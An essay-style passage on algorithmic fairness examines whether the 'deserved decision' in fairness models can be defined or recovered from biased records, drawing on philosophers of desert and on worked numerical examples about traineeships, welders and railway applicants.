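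More surprisingly, the prediction for a 50-year-old white woman with 30 prior offences fell from 94% to 53%, even though Bothmann and colleagues had not changed her record. It fell because the model trained on the altered data gave each prior offence about a third of its former weight. Prior offences would perhaps mean less in a just world, but she lives in the actual world, where nobody had treated her unjustly because of her race. Bothmann and colleagues stress that the experiment is only an illustration, but it shows that correcting one group's records can change how the other group's records count.

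In the traineeship example, the method would give 60% of disadvantaged applicants the certificate, so that 60% of each group deserved a place (assuming that the certificate meant as much in the corrected world as in ours). Twenty applicants would receive credit for a course they never took. That may be fair, but like the refused borrower who would have repaid, they have not done what is supposed to make them deserving. The textbook chapter points out that taking the idea to its conclusion would mean imagining people without the effects of centuries of oppression, and that a bank might then have to approve a large loan to somebody who cannot repay it.

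### Effort compared by rank

The economist John Roemer justifies comparing ranks in a way that stays closer to what people have actually done. In *Equality of Opportunity* (1998), he sorts people into types by circumstances for which they are not responsible, such as race or their parents' education. Effort also tends to differ between types. For example, children whose parents and teachers expect little of them may study less. Roemer treats the average amount of study in a type as another circumstance that no individual chose, and he holds individuals responsible only for how their effort ranks within their own type. He therefore counts two people at the same rank in their respective types as having tried equally hard, and thinks they should do equally well.

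To apply this to the traineeships, suppose that the applicants with certificates are the ones who rank highest for effort in their own group.

| Rank within own group | Certificate, S = 1 | Certificate, S = 0 | Deserving by record, S = 1 | Deserving by record, S = 0 | Deserving by rank, each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top 40 | yes | yes | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| next 20 | yes | no | 16 | 6 | 16 |
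| bottom 40 | no | no | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| all 100 | | | 60 | 50 | 60 |

The 10-point gap comes entirely from the middle row, where applicants have the same rank but only the advantaged ones hold the certificate. Roemer's rule removes the gap by treating the 20 disadvantaged applicants in that row as if they had the certificate. Equal treatment by rank could also mean treating the 20 advantaged applicants as if they had none, which would leave 50 deserving people in each group. Roemer prefers to do as much as possible for the worse-off type at each rank, which favours the first option if the firm has enough places.

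Y* is now independent of S overall, but no longer independent of S given the certificate. Among applicants without a certificate, 28 of 60 in the disadvantaged group (47%) are deserving, compared with 12 of 40 in the advantaged group (30%). In the κ extension, κ would be about −0.17 for people without the certificate and 0 for people with it. If V contains rank instead of the certificate, however, Y* is again independent of S given V. Ranks have the same distribution in every group by construction, so the overall rates must be equal too. Roemer and the defender of the narrow view can therefore both accept conditional independence, but they disagree about which facts belong in V.

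A Texas law works somewhat like this. It requires state-funded universities to admit every student who graduates in the top 10% of their high school class, so students compete with others who had the same teachers. The types here are schools, which seems better than defining types by race alone, because a student from the disadvantaged group who attended an excellent school doesn't need the correction.

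Roemer faces a serious problem, though, in deciding how finely to divide people. The firm could sort applicants by race, then by school, parents' income, number of siblings and so on. Each addition removes another unchosen advantage but leaves fewer people of each type to compare. Eventually everyone is alone in their type, and nobody can rank above anyone else. Roemer leaves it to each society to decide which circumstances count. In the chapter's summary, he traces disagreements about this to different views of "when the competition starts". We may well think it has not properly started when people apply to college but has by the time they apply for a senior post.

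### Must people deserve what makes them deserving?

Rawls may seem to show that the competition never starts. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he observed that nobody deserves their native talents or the family they were born into. Effort does not escape the point, because people's willingness to try depends on a character that their upbringing largely formed. Critics usually set out the argument as follows:

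1. A person deserves something because of a fact about them only if they also deserve that fact.
2. Nobody deserves their talents or upbringing, and these largely explain their efforts and achievements.
3. So nobody deserves anything because of their efforts and achievements.

If this argument works, it undermines Roemer's ranks as well as certificates, since a person's rank also depends on temperament and luck. Scholars dispute whether Rawls accepted the first premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Samuel Scheffler's reading, on which Rawls rejected only the idea that desert comes before justice. On this reading, people deserve whatever just principles assign to them.

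Robert Nozick and Alan Zaitchik replied in the 1970s that the first premise leads to a regress. To deserve a traineeship for her certificate, an applicant must deserve the certificate, then whatever makes her deserve the certificate, and so on without end. Nobody's life contains an endless series of deserved facts, so nobody could deserve anything, including thanks for a kindness or punishment for a crime. Anyone who thinks that people sometimes deserve things must therefore reject the premise. The argument doesn't refute a thoroughgoing sceptic, who will accept that nobody deserves anything, but such a sceptic has no use for Y* anyway.

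In *Desert* (1987), the philosopher George Sher looked for a weaker premise that avoids the regress. Perhaps people can generally deserve things for undeserved qualities, but one person cannot deserve more than another for something the other was unable to do. Sher argued that effort usually passes this test. Someone who tries less hard than another person may still have been able to try as hard, and someone who is easily distracted can often compensate by taking more care.

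This seems right about two pupils in the same classroom. It is much less reassuring about the traineeships, because a pupil whose school had no mathematics course could not have earned the certificate by trying harder. On Sher's weaker premise, the certificate does not make anyone more deserving than her. She may still not deserve a place, since she may not have done anything else to deserve one. The firm could compare applicants' desert better by asking which courses each applicant's school offered. That information would belong in V, and it would help the disadvantaged applicants whom injustice had held back, without helping those who chose not to take the course.

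### How people judge effort

Economists have tested whether ordinary people make this kind of allowance. In the main experiment of *Shallow Meritocracy* (Andre, 2025), workers chose how much work to do, and a fair lottery decided whether they could earn a high or a low rate for each piece of work. The low rate discouraged people from working. Andre asked a large, representative US sample to divide money between a low-rate worker and a high-rate worker according to what each deserved for their effort.

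On average, participants rewarded both workers' effort in the same way, regardless of the circumstances. Suppose, as an invented example, that a worker on the high rate completes 15 tasks, and one on the low rate completes 5 but would have completed 15 on the high rate. Someone who rewards actual effort, as in the narrow view, gives the first worker three quarters of the money. Someone who rewards the effort each would have made in equal circumstances, as in the corrected world, divides it equally. The participants mostly rewarded actual effort.

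They had different reasons. Some thought that people deserve to be rewarded for what they actually do. Others understood that the low rate had discouraged the worker, but made no correction because they could not know what he would otherwise have done. Good evidence might have changed the second group's minds, because their doubt was about evidence, not desert.

It's also unclear how far the result extends to unjust circumstances. Both workers had the same chance of the high rate, but children born into different school districts don't have equal chances. In a 2023 plan for further experiments, Andre asked how much the fair origin of the inequality matters. In any case, what most people reward may not be what people deserve. The finding matters more to a firm that wants to measure Y* by asking its managers which applicants are deserving. Managers who judge as the participants did would not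 adjust the certificates for applicants' circumstances, so their answers would seem to show that the disadvantaged group deserves less.

### Compounding injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that decision-makers can have a reason to help victims of injustice even if they caused none of it and judge everybody accurately. One of her examples is insurers who refused women, or charged them more, because their partners had beaten them. The insurers were right that a violent partner makes injury more likely, but they used the effects of a wrong as their reason for making its victim even worse off. Hellman calls this compounding injustice and holds that people have a duty to avoid it, though other reasons can outweigh that duty.

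The engineering firm does something similar when it refuses an applicant for lacking a certificate that her neglected school could not give her. On Hellman's account, the firm has some reason not to refuse her that does not depend on how much she deserves. It could agree with the narrow view that other applicants deserve the traineeship more, and still accept her. Zhang and colleagues would then have to count her place as preferential treatment, unless they redefined Y* to include the duty, but then Y* would no longer stand for what she deserves.

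The strength of the duty must depend on what is at stake for others. A firm can teach a trainee the mathematics she missed, so accepting her may do others little harm. A hospital that needs a surgeon next week cannot make up for a missed medical education, even if the candidate was unjustly denied one.

### Do unjust differences call for equal rates?

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, reject the general rule that decision-makers should favour two groups at the same rate where unjust treatment explains why the groups differ. They reject even the most plausible version of the rule they can find.

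Hertweck and colleagues separate potential from ability, which Friedler and colleagues had combined. People are born with a certain potential and, over their lives, develop it into the abilities they have as adults. Groups with equal potential can end up with unequal abilities. For instance, members of a group with less money may take odd jobs while others do unpaid internships. Hertweck and colleagues call whatever comes between potential and ability "life's bias". This bias is not always unjust. Some philosophers see no injustice in the advantage children gain when their parents read to them at bedtime. Luck egalitarians disagree, because they object to any inequality for which people are not responsible.

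The rule they test therefore requires equal rates if and only if the groups have equal potential and look different because of either unjust life's bias or measurement errors. They give two counterexamples, neither of which involves measurement errors.

In the first example, two groups, green and orange, have the same natural risk of a severe congenital disorder. Discrimination has forced mothers in the green group to live near chemical factories, where pollution raises the risk. A treatment before birth prevents the disorder but causes recurrent migraine, and doctors can predict perfectly who needs it. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 green pregnancies need the treatment, compared with 10 in every 1,000 orange ones. To equalise the rates, doctors would have to treat healthy children or leave sick ones untreated. Either way, somebody would be worse off and nobody would be better off, so no individual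 has a complaint against the unequal rates, even though an injustice caused them.

This example refutes the rule as a general claim. It has less force for jobs and loans, because it works only if nobody wants the treatment without needing it. Nearly every applicant wants the traineeship, so those the firm refuses have something to complain about. Hertweck and colleagues reply that some familiar goods resemble the treatment, since a place at an overly demanding university may harm a student. That is true of some applicants, but hardly of most.

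In the second, opposite counterexample, a computer system sends drones to rescue people after a flood. Most of the orange group live in the crowded city and most of the green group in the suburbs, only because each group slightly prefers to live among its own members. A drone is more likely to save somebody in the city, so a system that maximises the number of rescues might give orange people ten times the green group's chance of survival. Hertweck and colleagues argue that fairness calls for more equal chances, although no injustice put the green group in the suburbs. They admit that this case is less decisive, and would balance equality against the number of lives saved.

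They argue that chances should be equal because everyone equally deserves to be saved. An address helps predict whether a rescue will succeed, but it has no bearing on whether a person deserves to be rescued. If they are right, Y* = 1 for everybody in the flood, and the deserved rates are equal without any assumption about potential or past injustice. The certificate is harder to dismiss than an address, because most people who have one worked for it.

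## Why independence from the attribute is not enough

Suppose an employer flips a coin for each applicant and interviews those whose coin lands heads. The result does not depend on anyone's group, so it is independent of S given V, but nobody deserves an interview because a coin landed heads. Zhang and colleagues use this example to show that conditional independence is a basic requirement and does not define Y*. Apart from their phrase "actions, efforts, or abilities", they say little about what else a deserved decision needs.

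### How much the assumption allows

Let D be a decision of the form D = h(V, C), where h is any function at all and C is pure chance, independent of S and V. Among people in group s with characteristics v,

P(D = 1 | S = s, V = v) = P(h(v, C) = 1).

The right-hand side does not contain s, so D is independent of S given V, however foolish h may be.

Conversely, any decision that is independent of S given V has the same joint distribution with S and V as one made using only V and a random number. Let q(v) be the share of people with characteristics v who receive the favourable result. An employer could draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each person and favour those whose number fell below q(v). With four kinds of applicant in each of two groups, there are eight probabilities to set. Conditional independence requires both groups to have the same probability for each kind of applicant,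 which leaves four, and it does not restrict those four.

The coin flip also has both properties that Zhang and colleagues prove for τ. The best prediction of a fair coin is 0.5 for everyone, with an average cross-entropy loss of log 2 (about 0.69), and knowing S does not reduce this loss. The score of 0.5 is also calibrated, because half the people in each group get heads. Zhang and colleagues later assume that some recorded characteristic helps to predict Y*, which excludes the coin flip but would not exclude a rule that favoured the least able.

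### Five rules for the same applicants

Suppose 400 people apply to a firm as welders, 200 from each group. V contains three facts about each applicant: whether they passed a practical welding test, whether they are right-handed, and whether their postcode is north or south of the river. In each group, 100 people passed the test and 180 are right-handed. In the advantaged group, 180 live north of the river, compared with 20 in the disadvantaged group. Within each group, neither handedness nor address is related to the test results. Assume for now that people deserve an interview exactly when they passed the test.

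| Whom the firm interviews | Interviewed, S = 1 | Interviewed, S = 0 | Of the 200 who passed | Of the 200 who failed | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| those who passed | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| those who get heads (on average) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| everyone | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| right-handed people | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 200 |
| those who failed | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 | 400 |
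| people from the north | 180 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Every rule in the table satisfies conditional independence. Other fairness criteria do not help much. Only the postcode rule gives the two groups different interview rates. It is also the only rule that gives equally deserving people in different groups different chances, which Loi and colleagues would forbid.

The coin flip lacks a desert base. An applicant's coin landing heads is in a thin sense a fact about her, but she is not responsible for it, and it has nothing to do with welding.

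Interviewing everyone gives 200 people an interview they did not deserve. It treats the other 200 correctly only by luck, since they would have been interviewed even if they had failed. Treating everyone the same is not wrong in itself, however. If everyone in a flood equally deserves rescue, sending a drone to everyone gives them what they deserve.

The firm consistently selects applicants by a real fact about them, that they are right-handed, but this is the wrong fact to use. *Relative notions of fairness* suggests that people might find a single employer's refusal of left-handed applicants merely arbitrary, and would worry more if people began losing opportunities everywhere because of their handedness. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman hold a similar view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness. Suppose a lender's model rejects people called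 Jamila because a few Jamilas in its data happened to default. Creel and Hellman think such arbitrariness is not a moral concern in itself, but can become one if every lender uses the same model. Judged by desert, however, the 20 left-handed welders who passed the test have a complaint against this firm even if every other firm will see them, because they deserved interviews. The complaint may be small, since they can go elsewhere.

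Interviewing the people who failed bases the decision on the right fact but applies it the wrong way round. A college with places on a free refresher course might sensibly invite the same 200 people, so the problem is partly the treatment they are selected for, which here is an interview.

### Stand-ins for the attribute

The postcode rule does not use S, but it interviews 90% of one group and 10% of the other. It satisfies conditional independence only because the postcode is in V. Among people with the same test result and handedness, the decision depends heavily on S.

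If the two groups lived entirely apart, V would determine S exactly. Every decision would then be independent of S given V, even an open ban on applicants from the disadvantaged group. An analyst who keeps adding facts to V, perhaps to avoid missing a desert base, may therefore end up with an assumption that rules out no decisions.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, prove that when one feature can reveal a protected attribute, two rules always exist that agree about every real applicant even though only one uses the attribute. In their German credit data, none of the single women was borrowing to buy a car, so "single and buying a car" is a reason that applies only to men.

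One could try to forbid proxies for the attribute, but people disagree about what makes a trait a proxy. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, compares several accounts. On Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz's account, a trait is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected attribute. This covers an insurer that is barred from using genetic information but notices who has joined a Facebook group for people with a genetic disease. It doesn't cover postcodes in lending, because a postcode also predicts repayment through wealth and income. On another account, a trait is a proxy if past injustice explains its correlation with the protected attribute. That covers postcodes and race, but probably not the Facebook group, since patients would seek each other out in a just society too.

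Hellman argues that calling a trait a proxy means saying that we should treat it as we treat the protected trait, so we have to know why the law protects the latter. Sonna and Grastien's logic similarly relies on a judgement made outside it. To say when a decision is fair, they assume that people have an "aptitude" independent of their group, and that someone can match people of equal aptitude across groups.

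An account of desert can avoid some of the difficulty of deciding what counts as a stand-in for a sensitive attribute. Living north of the river does not make a welder deserve an interview, so a rule that selects welders on that basis is wrong whether or not postcode counts as a stand-in for race.

### Conditions to add

The failures of the five rules suggest three further conditions:

- Relevance: the decision depends on desert bases and on nothing else.
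- Direction: having more of a base, with everything else the same, never lowers a person's chance of success.
- Fit: the treatment is one that people deserve on that base.

Relevance excludes the coin flip, the preference for right-handed people and the postcode rule. Interviewing those who failed satisfies relevance, because it depends only on the test, but it violates direction. Interviewing everyone satisfies both relevance and direction, because the decision depends on nothing and nobody's chance ever falls. But it violates fit, because failing the test does not make anyone deserve an interview.

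Relevance provides most of what independence seemed to provide. Together with the other two premises of the argument from desert, it implies conditional independence, but someone who has established only conditional independence knows very little about relevance.

Direction holds as a claim about desert, even though employers sometimes turn down people who are overqualified. In the callback experiment, the researchers gave their better résumés extra experience, honours or skills, but took care not to make the applicants overqualified. A firm might refuse a welder with twenty years' experience because it expects her to leave within months. That may be prudent, but her experience has not made her less deserving. The condition's weakness is that it ranks two applicants only when one is at least as good as the other in every respect. If one welder scored 90 on the test and has worked for two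 years, and another scored 70 and has worked for ten, it does not say which is more deserving.

Fit is the hardest condition to apply. Massachusetts once gave veterans a lifetime preference for state civil service jobs. When the US Supreme Court considered the law in 1979, 97.7% of veterans were men, since the armed forces had closed most positions to women. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Court did not treat veteran status as a proxy for sex because it saw no evidence that legislators had meant to exclude women. Military service is something a person has done, and it is a plausible base for deserving gratitude or a pension. It is much less clearly a base for deserving a clerk's job ahead of a better clerk. If service is a base at all, the preference could satisfy relevance and direction but still fail fit, because a job preference may not be what veterans deserve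 for their service.

Relevance, direction and fit together are still not quite enough. Suppose that welders can also deserve an interview for years of careful work without an accident. A firm that looks only at the test satisfies all three conditions, but it refuses a man with twenty faultless years who happened to do badly on the test. A decision is deserved if and only if it takes account of every base, gives each its proper weight, and puts the cut-off in the right place. But these conditions amount to requiring that people get what their bases make them deserve, which is close to a definition of desert. They can still help someone check a proposed Y*, provided that person already has a view about what welders deserve.

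### Why the data cannot supply them

Suppose a statistician receives two files of the welders' records, with columns labelled A, B and C and no explanation of what they mean. In the first, the firm has interviewed exactly the people with A = 1, who passed the test. In the second, it has interviewed exactly those with A = 0, who failed. Half of each group passed, and the test result is unrelated to the other columns within each group. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 in column A therefore turns the joint distribution of one file into that of the other. Any criterion that uses only probabilities and does not depend on how the columns are coded must give the same result for both files, even though the firm made no mistakes in the first and 400 in the second.

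Column B raises the same problem without any swapping. It records who is right-handed, but the numbers would be the same if it recorded who holds a safety licence, and a firm could reasonably refuse unlicensed welders. A larger file would only give the statistician better estimates of the same probabilities. With records of how well people later welded, she could learn which columns predict good welding, but somebody would still have to decide that good welding, rather than willingness to work for low pay, is what makes an applicant deserving.

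*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) treats fairness as a property of predictions, and justice as a property of the principle by which an institution distributes a good. It lists four such principles: equality, desert, need and efficiency. An institution could follow any of them using only V, so conditional independence does not favour desert over the other three. The paper also suggests that a bank which lends to the people most likely to repay approximates the desert principle. This seems wrong, for the reason that the heir and the factory worker illustrated, and such a bank is pursuing something closer to efficiency.

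### Similar people and better-qualified people

The same gap appears in definitions of fairness that compare individuals instead of groups. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that a rule should treat people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task, which is now called individual fairness. Applying it requires a measure of the distance between any two people. If that measure counts two welders as close whenever they live on the same side of the river, the postcode rule satisfies individual fairness, and the cheap-labour employer can satisfy it too.

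Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, notes that legal philosophers have criticised the maxim "treat like cases alike" as empty, because the measure of likeness has to contain the moral judgement. Suppose two applicants to a college have the same examination score, but one took the examination in her second language. An admissions officer could call them equally qualified, or call her the better candidate because she must have known more or worked harder. A college that blames discrimination for a 100-point gap in test scores could count a 1500 from one group as equal to a 1600 from the other. Some researchers have tried to learn the measure from a panel of experts who compare pairs of candidates. This may be a sensible way to find out what the panel thinks, but its members still have to decide what makes two candidates alike.

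In 2016, Matthew Joseph and colleagues proposed a different standard, often called meritocratic fairness, that "less qualified individuals should not be favored over more qualified individuals". This is the direction condition, with qualification as the base. They measure qualification by the true but unknown probability that a person has the label the model is meant to predict, such as succeeding at an interview. If the label is "would stay for five years without a raise", the applicants most likely to accept those terms count as the best qualified. The coin flip also meets this standard, because it gives everyone the same chance.

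### When a lottery is fair

A coin flip can still be the right way to decide. Suppose 40 welders have equally good records and the firm has time for only 10 interviews. *Relative notions of fairness* notes in a footnote that, in cases like this, those who miss out might not object that they were treated unfairly.

In his 1990 paper "Fairness", the philosopher John Broome argued that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, where a claim is a reason to give someone a thing because we owe it to them. When several people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, some of them must go without, but a lottery at least gives each an equal chance. The draw is fair even though the ten welders who win it deserve interviews no more than the other thirty. Drawing lots between someone who passed the test and someone who failed would be unfair, because their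 claims differ. So a firm must judge what gives people a claim before it can tell whether a lottery is appropriate.

No value of the desert decision Y* suits these 40 people. If they all deserve interviews, Y* = 1 for everyone, and the degree of unfairness counts the 30 refusals as discrimination. If none of them does, Y* = 0 for everyone, and it counts the 10 interviews as preferential treatment. Setting Y* equal to the result of the draw would remove all the unfairness, but it would mean claiming that the ten winners deserved to be drawn.

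### Are the other criteria even necessary?

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) also uses coins to argue against most of the usual criteria of fairness. In its example, each person is given a coin at random and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

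| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels on the coins | 12 of 0.75, 8 of 0.125 | 10 of 0.6, 10 of 0.4 |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| People for whom it predicts heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails people with a wrong prediction | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Heads people with a wrong prediction | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

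The algorithm violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, including statistical parity and both halves of equalised odds. But nobody is worse off because of their room, and no other method would predict better. Hedden concludes that these ten criteria are not necessary for fairness. Calibration is the only one the example does not rule out as necessary, and he thinks it is probably not sufficient.

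The example also shows that fair prediction differs from desert. If V is the label and the toss takes the place of Y*, conditional independence holds and τ(V) is the number on the label, so the algorithm predicts the toss fairly even though nobody deserves its result.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply in *People are not coins* that each label describes one person's own coin and could be checked by tossing that coin a thousand times. Nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times, so a score for reoffending has to come from the records of other people. They argue that people have some right to be treated as individuals, and that predictions based on other people may therefore have to meet extra conditions, such as equalised odds. This limits what the coin example proves, but Hedden has a second version in which the algorithm predicts something like reoffending from any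 features, and only the assignment to rooms is random. If its scores are calibrated, the other ten criteria can still fail without anyone suffering because of their room.

But random rooms have no history of oppression, and some philosophers think this makes the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Gray Grant's concern about poor people who would repay a loan but have trouble showing it, because they share an address and many other features with people who would not. Many of the third bank's deserving disadvantaged applicants were in this position.

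Other critics doubt that calibration is special. People like it because a score then seems to mean the same thing for every group. Lily Hu, in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), replies that everyone belongs to many groups at once. A score of 0.6 may be right for men and for women but wrong for men over fifty, and only perfect predictions would be calibrated for every group. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes more moderately that miscalibration is unfair only in some cases.

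Calibration can also conflict with desert. In a footnote, Hedden supposes that the coins have no labels, but that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of heads and every coin in room B a 0.3 chance. An algorithm can then be calibrated only if it uses the room, and Hedden would let it do so if he had to choose. That is surely right for predicting coins. But if heads stood for deserving a job, an employer who scored people by their room would be judging them by a fact that doesn't make them more or less deserving.

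### Matching a criterion to desert

Leben (2020), in *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning*, takes the opposite approach to Hedden, starting with theories of justice and asking which criterion each one supports. For desert, he begins with an example in which Alice and Bob have put 3 dollars and 2 dollars into a project that now pays 10. Alice worked for only one of her dollars and got the others by luck, while Bob worked for both of his. Dividing the 10 dollars by contribution gives Alice 6 and Bob 4, while dividing it by work gives Alice a third and Bob two thirds.

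For algorithms, Leben translates the desert principle into a form of conditional statistical parity. Groups must receive favourable predictions at equal rates among people who are alike in the traits that result from work. In a parole decision, prior convictions might count, but the education of a prisoner's parents would not, however well it predicted reoffending. This improves on the assumption that Y* is independent of S given V, because it restricts V to traits that result from work.

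Leben accepts that the hard part is deciding which traits those are. One option he considers is comparing only the people who really have the trait, which gives equal opportunity. He invents a parole tool that labels half of the white prisoners and half of the Black prisoners high risk, and 90% of those labels are correct in both groups. But the tool identifies 93% of the white prisoners who would reoffend and only 64% of the Black ones, so it fails this version of the test. It is also odd to treat a future crime as the result of work. Leben also reports the objection, familiar from Rawls, that nobody can separate work from luck. The replies to Rawls apply here too.

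The translation also loses part of the principle. When Leben divides the money, Bob gets more than Alice because he worked more. Conditional parity requires only that equally hard-working people in different groups fare equally well on average. A parole board that flipped coins would satisfy it, and so would one that released the prisoners with the most convictions. To recover the missing part, one would also have to check that people who worked more fared better than others in the same group who worked less.

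## Recovering deserved decisions from biased records

A bank's or employer's records contain S, V and Y but never Y*, the decision each person deserved. To estimate τ, the probability that someone with characteristics V deserves the favourable decision, Zhang and colleagues add two assumptions to conditional independence. The first concerns who gains and who loses from unfairness. The second is that an auxiliary variable, Z, predicts what people deserve but does not affect how unfairly they are treated.

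Suppose a railway company receives 4,000 applications for driver training. Every applicant sits an aptitude test, but the managers choose whom to interview before anyone marks it. The test result is Z, with Z = 1 for a pass. The files contain nothing else that distinguishes applicants. Let μsz be the share of applicants in group s with result z who get an interview.

| Group | Test result | Applicants | Interviews | Observed rate |
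|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | fail | 1,000 | 180 | μ00 = 0.18 |
| S = 0 | pass | 1,000 | 360 | μ01 = 0.36 |
| S = 1 | fail | 1,000 | 440 | μ10 = 0.44 |
| S = 1 | pass | 1,000 | 680 | μ11 = 0.68 |

### What conditional independence leaves open

Conditional independence requires the deserving share to be the same in both groups at each test result. Call it τ0 for people who failed and τ1 for people who passed. Any two values between 0 and 1 are consistent with the table. Somebody could claim that 90% of those who failed deserve an interview and only 10% of those who passed. This would fit if the managers paid no attention to desert, so that deserving and undeserving people in the same row had the same chance of an interview. For every τz,

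μsz = τz μsz + (1 − τz) μsz.

More applications would not help, because the decisions in this scenario contain no information about desert. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* makes the same point about its hidden variable, the "fair decision", which could end up unrelated to anything in the data if the model were fitted without a further restriction.

The table gives four observed rates but has twelve unknowns, three in each row: the share of deserving people, the rate at which the managers refuse deserving people, and the rate at which the managers favour undeserving people. Conditional independence reduces the four deserving shares to two, which leaves ten unknowns.

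### Errors in one direction

The next assumption is that unfairness never helps the disadvantaged group or harms the advantaged one. The managers never interview an undeserving member of the disadvantaged group or refuse a deserving member of the advantaged group. They may refuse deserving disadvantaged applicants at a rate αz and interview undeserving advantaged ones at a rate βz, as long as both rates are below 100%.

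Everyone interviewed from the disadvantaged group is then deserving, and everyone refused from the advantaged group is undeserving:

μ0z = τz(1 − αz) and 1 − μ1z = (1 − τz)(1 − βz).

Since 1 − αz and 1 − βz are at most 1, the first equation gives μ0z ≤ τz and the second gives τz ≤ μ1z. Together,

μ0z ≤ τz ≤ μ1z.

So between 18% and 44% of the people who failed the test deserve an interview, and between 36% and 68% of those who passed.

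These bounds are rather wide, but in this example we already know the degree of unfairness, θ, exactly. Among people who failed, the managers unfairly refused 1,000(τ0 − 0.18) disadvantaged applicants and unfairly favoured 1,000(0.44 − τ0) advantaged ones. These numbers add up to 260, because τ0 cancels. The same sum for people who passed is 320. The managers therefore made 580 unfair decisions out of 4,000, so θ = 0.145 whatever τ0 and τ1 are.

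In general, if the two groups are the same size at every value of V, θ is half the average gap between their observed rates. Otherwise, the gap at each value of V must be multiplied by a factor between the smaller group's share of applicants and the larger group's share. The gap can replace θ only when the errors are one-sided, as the example of the third bank's officers showed. Z is then needed only to find τ and to divide the 580 unfair decisions into discrimination and preferential treatment.

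One-sided errors are common in other records. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (Mondal and Wang, 2024) gives the example of surveys about food stamps, an American benefit for people on low incomes. Some recipients are ashamed and hide that they receive it, while few other people falsely say that they do. Research cited in the paper found misreporting rates of 23% in one large US survey and 50% in another.

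In those surveys, however, the respondents know the truth about themselves. Managers do not know what each applicant deserves, so even perfectly fair managers will make mistakes about both groups. The third bank approved everybody with a good repayment record and refused everybody else. Its approval rates for each kind of record were therefore the same in both groups, so the upper and lower bounds coincide, and the method would conclude that 100% of people with good records and 0% of the others deserve loans. The true figures were 70% and 20%. The method would also put θ at 0, although a quarter of the bank's decisions were wrong.

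One could avoid this by defining Y* as the decision the managers would have made without group bias but with their honest mistakes. The assumption is then much more plausible, but some applicants with Y* = 1 do not deserve an interview and some with Y* = 0 do.

### What the auxiliary variable adds

The last assumption has two parts. First, the test result must predict desert, so that τ0 and τ1 differ. Secondly, it must not affect the rates of unfairness. The managers refuse the same proportion of deserving disadvantaged applicants whether they passed or failed, so α0 and α1 are both α. Likewise, β0 and β1 are both β. Four unknowns remain, and there are four equations:

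μ0z = τz(1 − α) and 1 − μ1z = (1 − τz)(1 − β), for z = 0 and z = 1.

Dividing the first equation at z = 1 by the same equation at z = 0 removes α. Doing the same with the second removes β:

r = μ01/μ00 = τ1/τ0 and q = (1 − μ11)/(1 − μ10) = (1 − τ1)/(1 − τ0).

Discrimination lowers both disadvantaged rates in the same proportion, so their ratio is still the ratio of the deserving shares. Preferential treatment does the same to the refusal rates in the advantaged group. Substituting τ1 = rτ0 into the second ratio gives 1 − rτ0 = q(1 − τ0), and therefore

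τ0 = (1 − q)/(r − q) and τ1 = rτ0.

For the railway company, r = 0.36/0.18 = 2 and q = 0.32/0.56 = 4/7, so τ0 = (3/7)/(10/7) = 0.3 and τ1 = 0.6. The unfairness rates are α = 1 − 0.18/0.3 = 0.4 and β = 1 − 0.56/0.7 = 0.2.

| Group | Test result | Deserving | Interviews | Unfair decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | fail | 300 | 180 | 120 refused |
| S = 0 | pass | 600 | 360 | 240 refused |
| S = 1 | fail | 300 | 440 | 140 favoured |
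| S = 1 | pass | 600 | 680 | 80 favoured |

The answer requires data from both groups. From the disadvantaged group alone, we could learn only that τ1 is twice τ0, so τ0 = 0.2 and τ1 = 0.4 would also fit. Mondal and Wang use the same kind of auxiliary variable without a sensitive attribute, and they obtain bounds instead of exact values, even when errors are one-sided.

The formula also gives an answer for the first bank, whose officers approved 90% of advantaged applicants with good repayment records and 30% of those with poor ones, compared with 40% and 10% of disadvantaged applicants. If the repayment record is Z, 89% of applicants with good records deserve loans, as do 22% of those with poor ones. The officers refused 55% of the disadvantaged applicants who deserved loans. They turned down 120 disadvantaged applicants with good records, of whom about 98 deserved approval.

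### The coin flip, and other decisions that fit

Conditional independence allowed Y* to be a coin flip, but the auxiliary variable rules this out. If a coin determined what people deserved, τ0 and τ1 would both be 0.5, r and q would both be 1, and the formula would give 0/0. In the railway company's records, people who passed were interviewed more often. If desert were a coin flip, the only explanation for this would be that the managers' unfairness depended on the test result, contrary to the assumption.

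The recovered decisions can still depend on luck. Suppose that in each group, 400 of the 1,000 people who failed deserve an interview, as do 800 of those who passed. A clerk loses the files of a quarter of the deserving people, chosen at random from both groups, and the managers then treat these applicants as undeserving. The remaining 300 and 600 go through the same unfair process as before. The interview numbers match the table, so the formula returns 0.3 and 0.6 and counts everyone whose file the clerk lost as undeserving. Anything that happens equally to both groups before the unfairness, including an employer's preference for cheap labour, becomes part of Y*.

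### Clear cases and borderline cases

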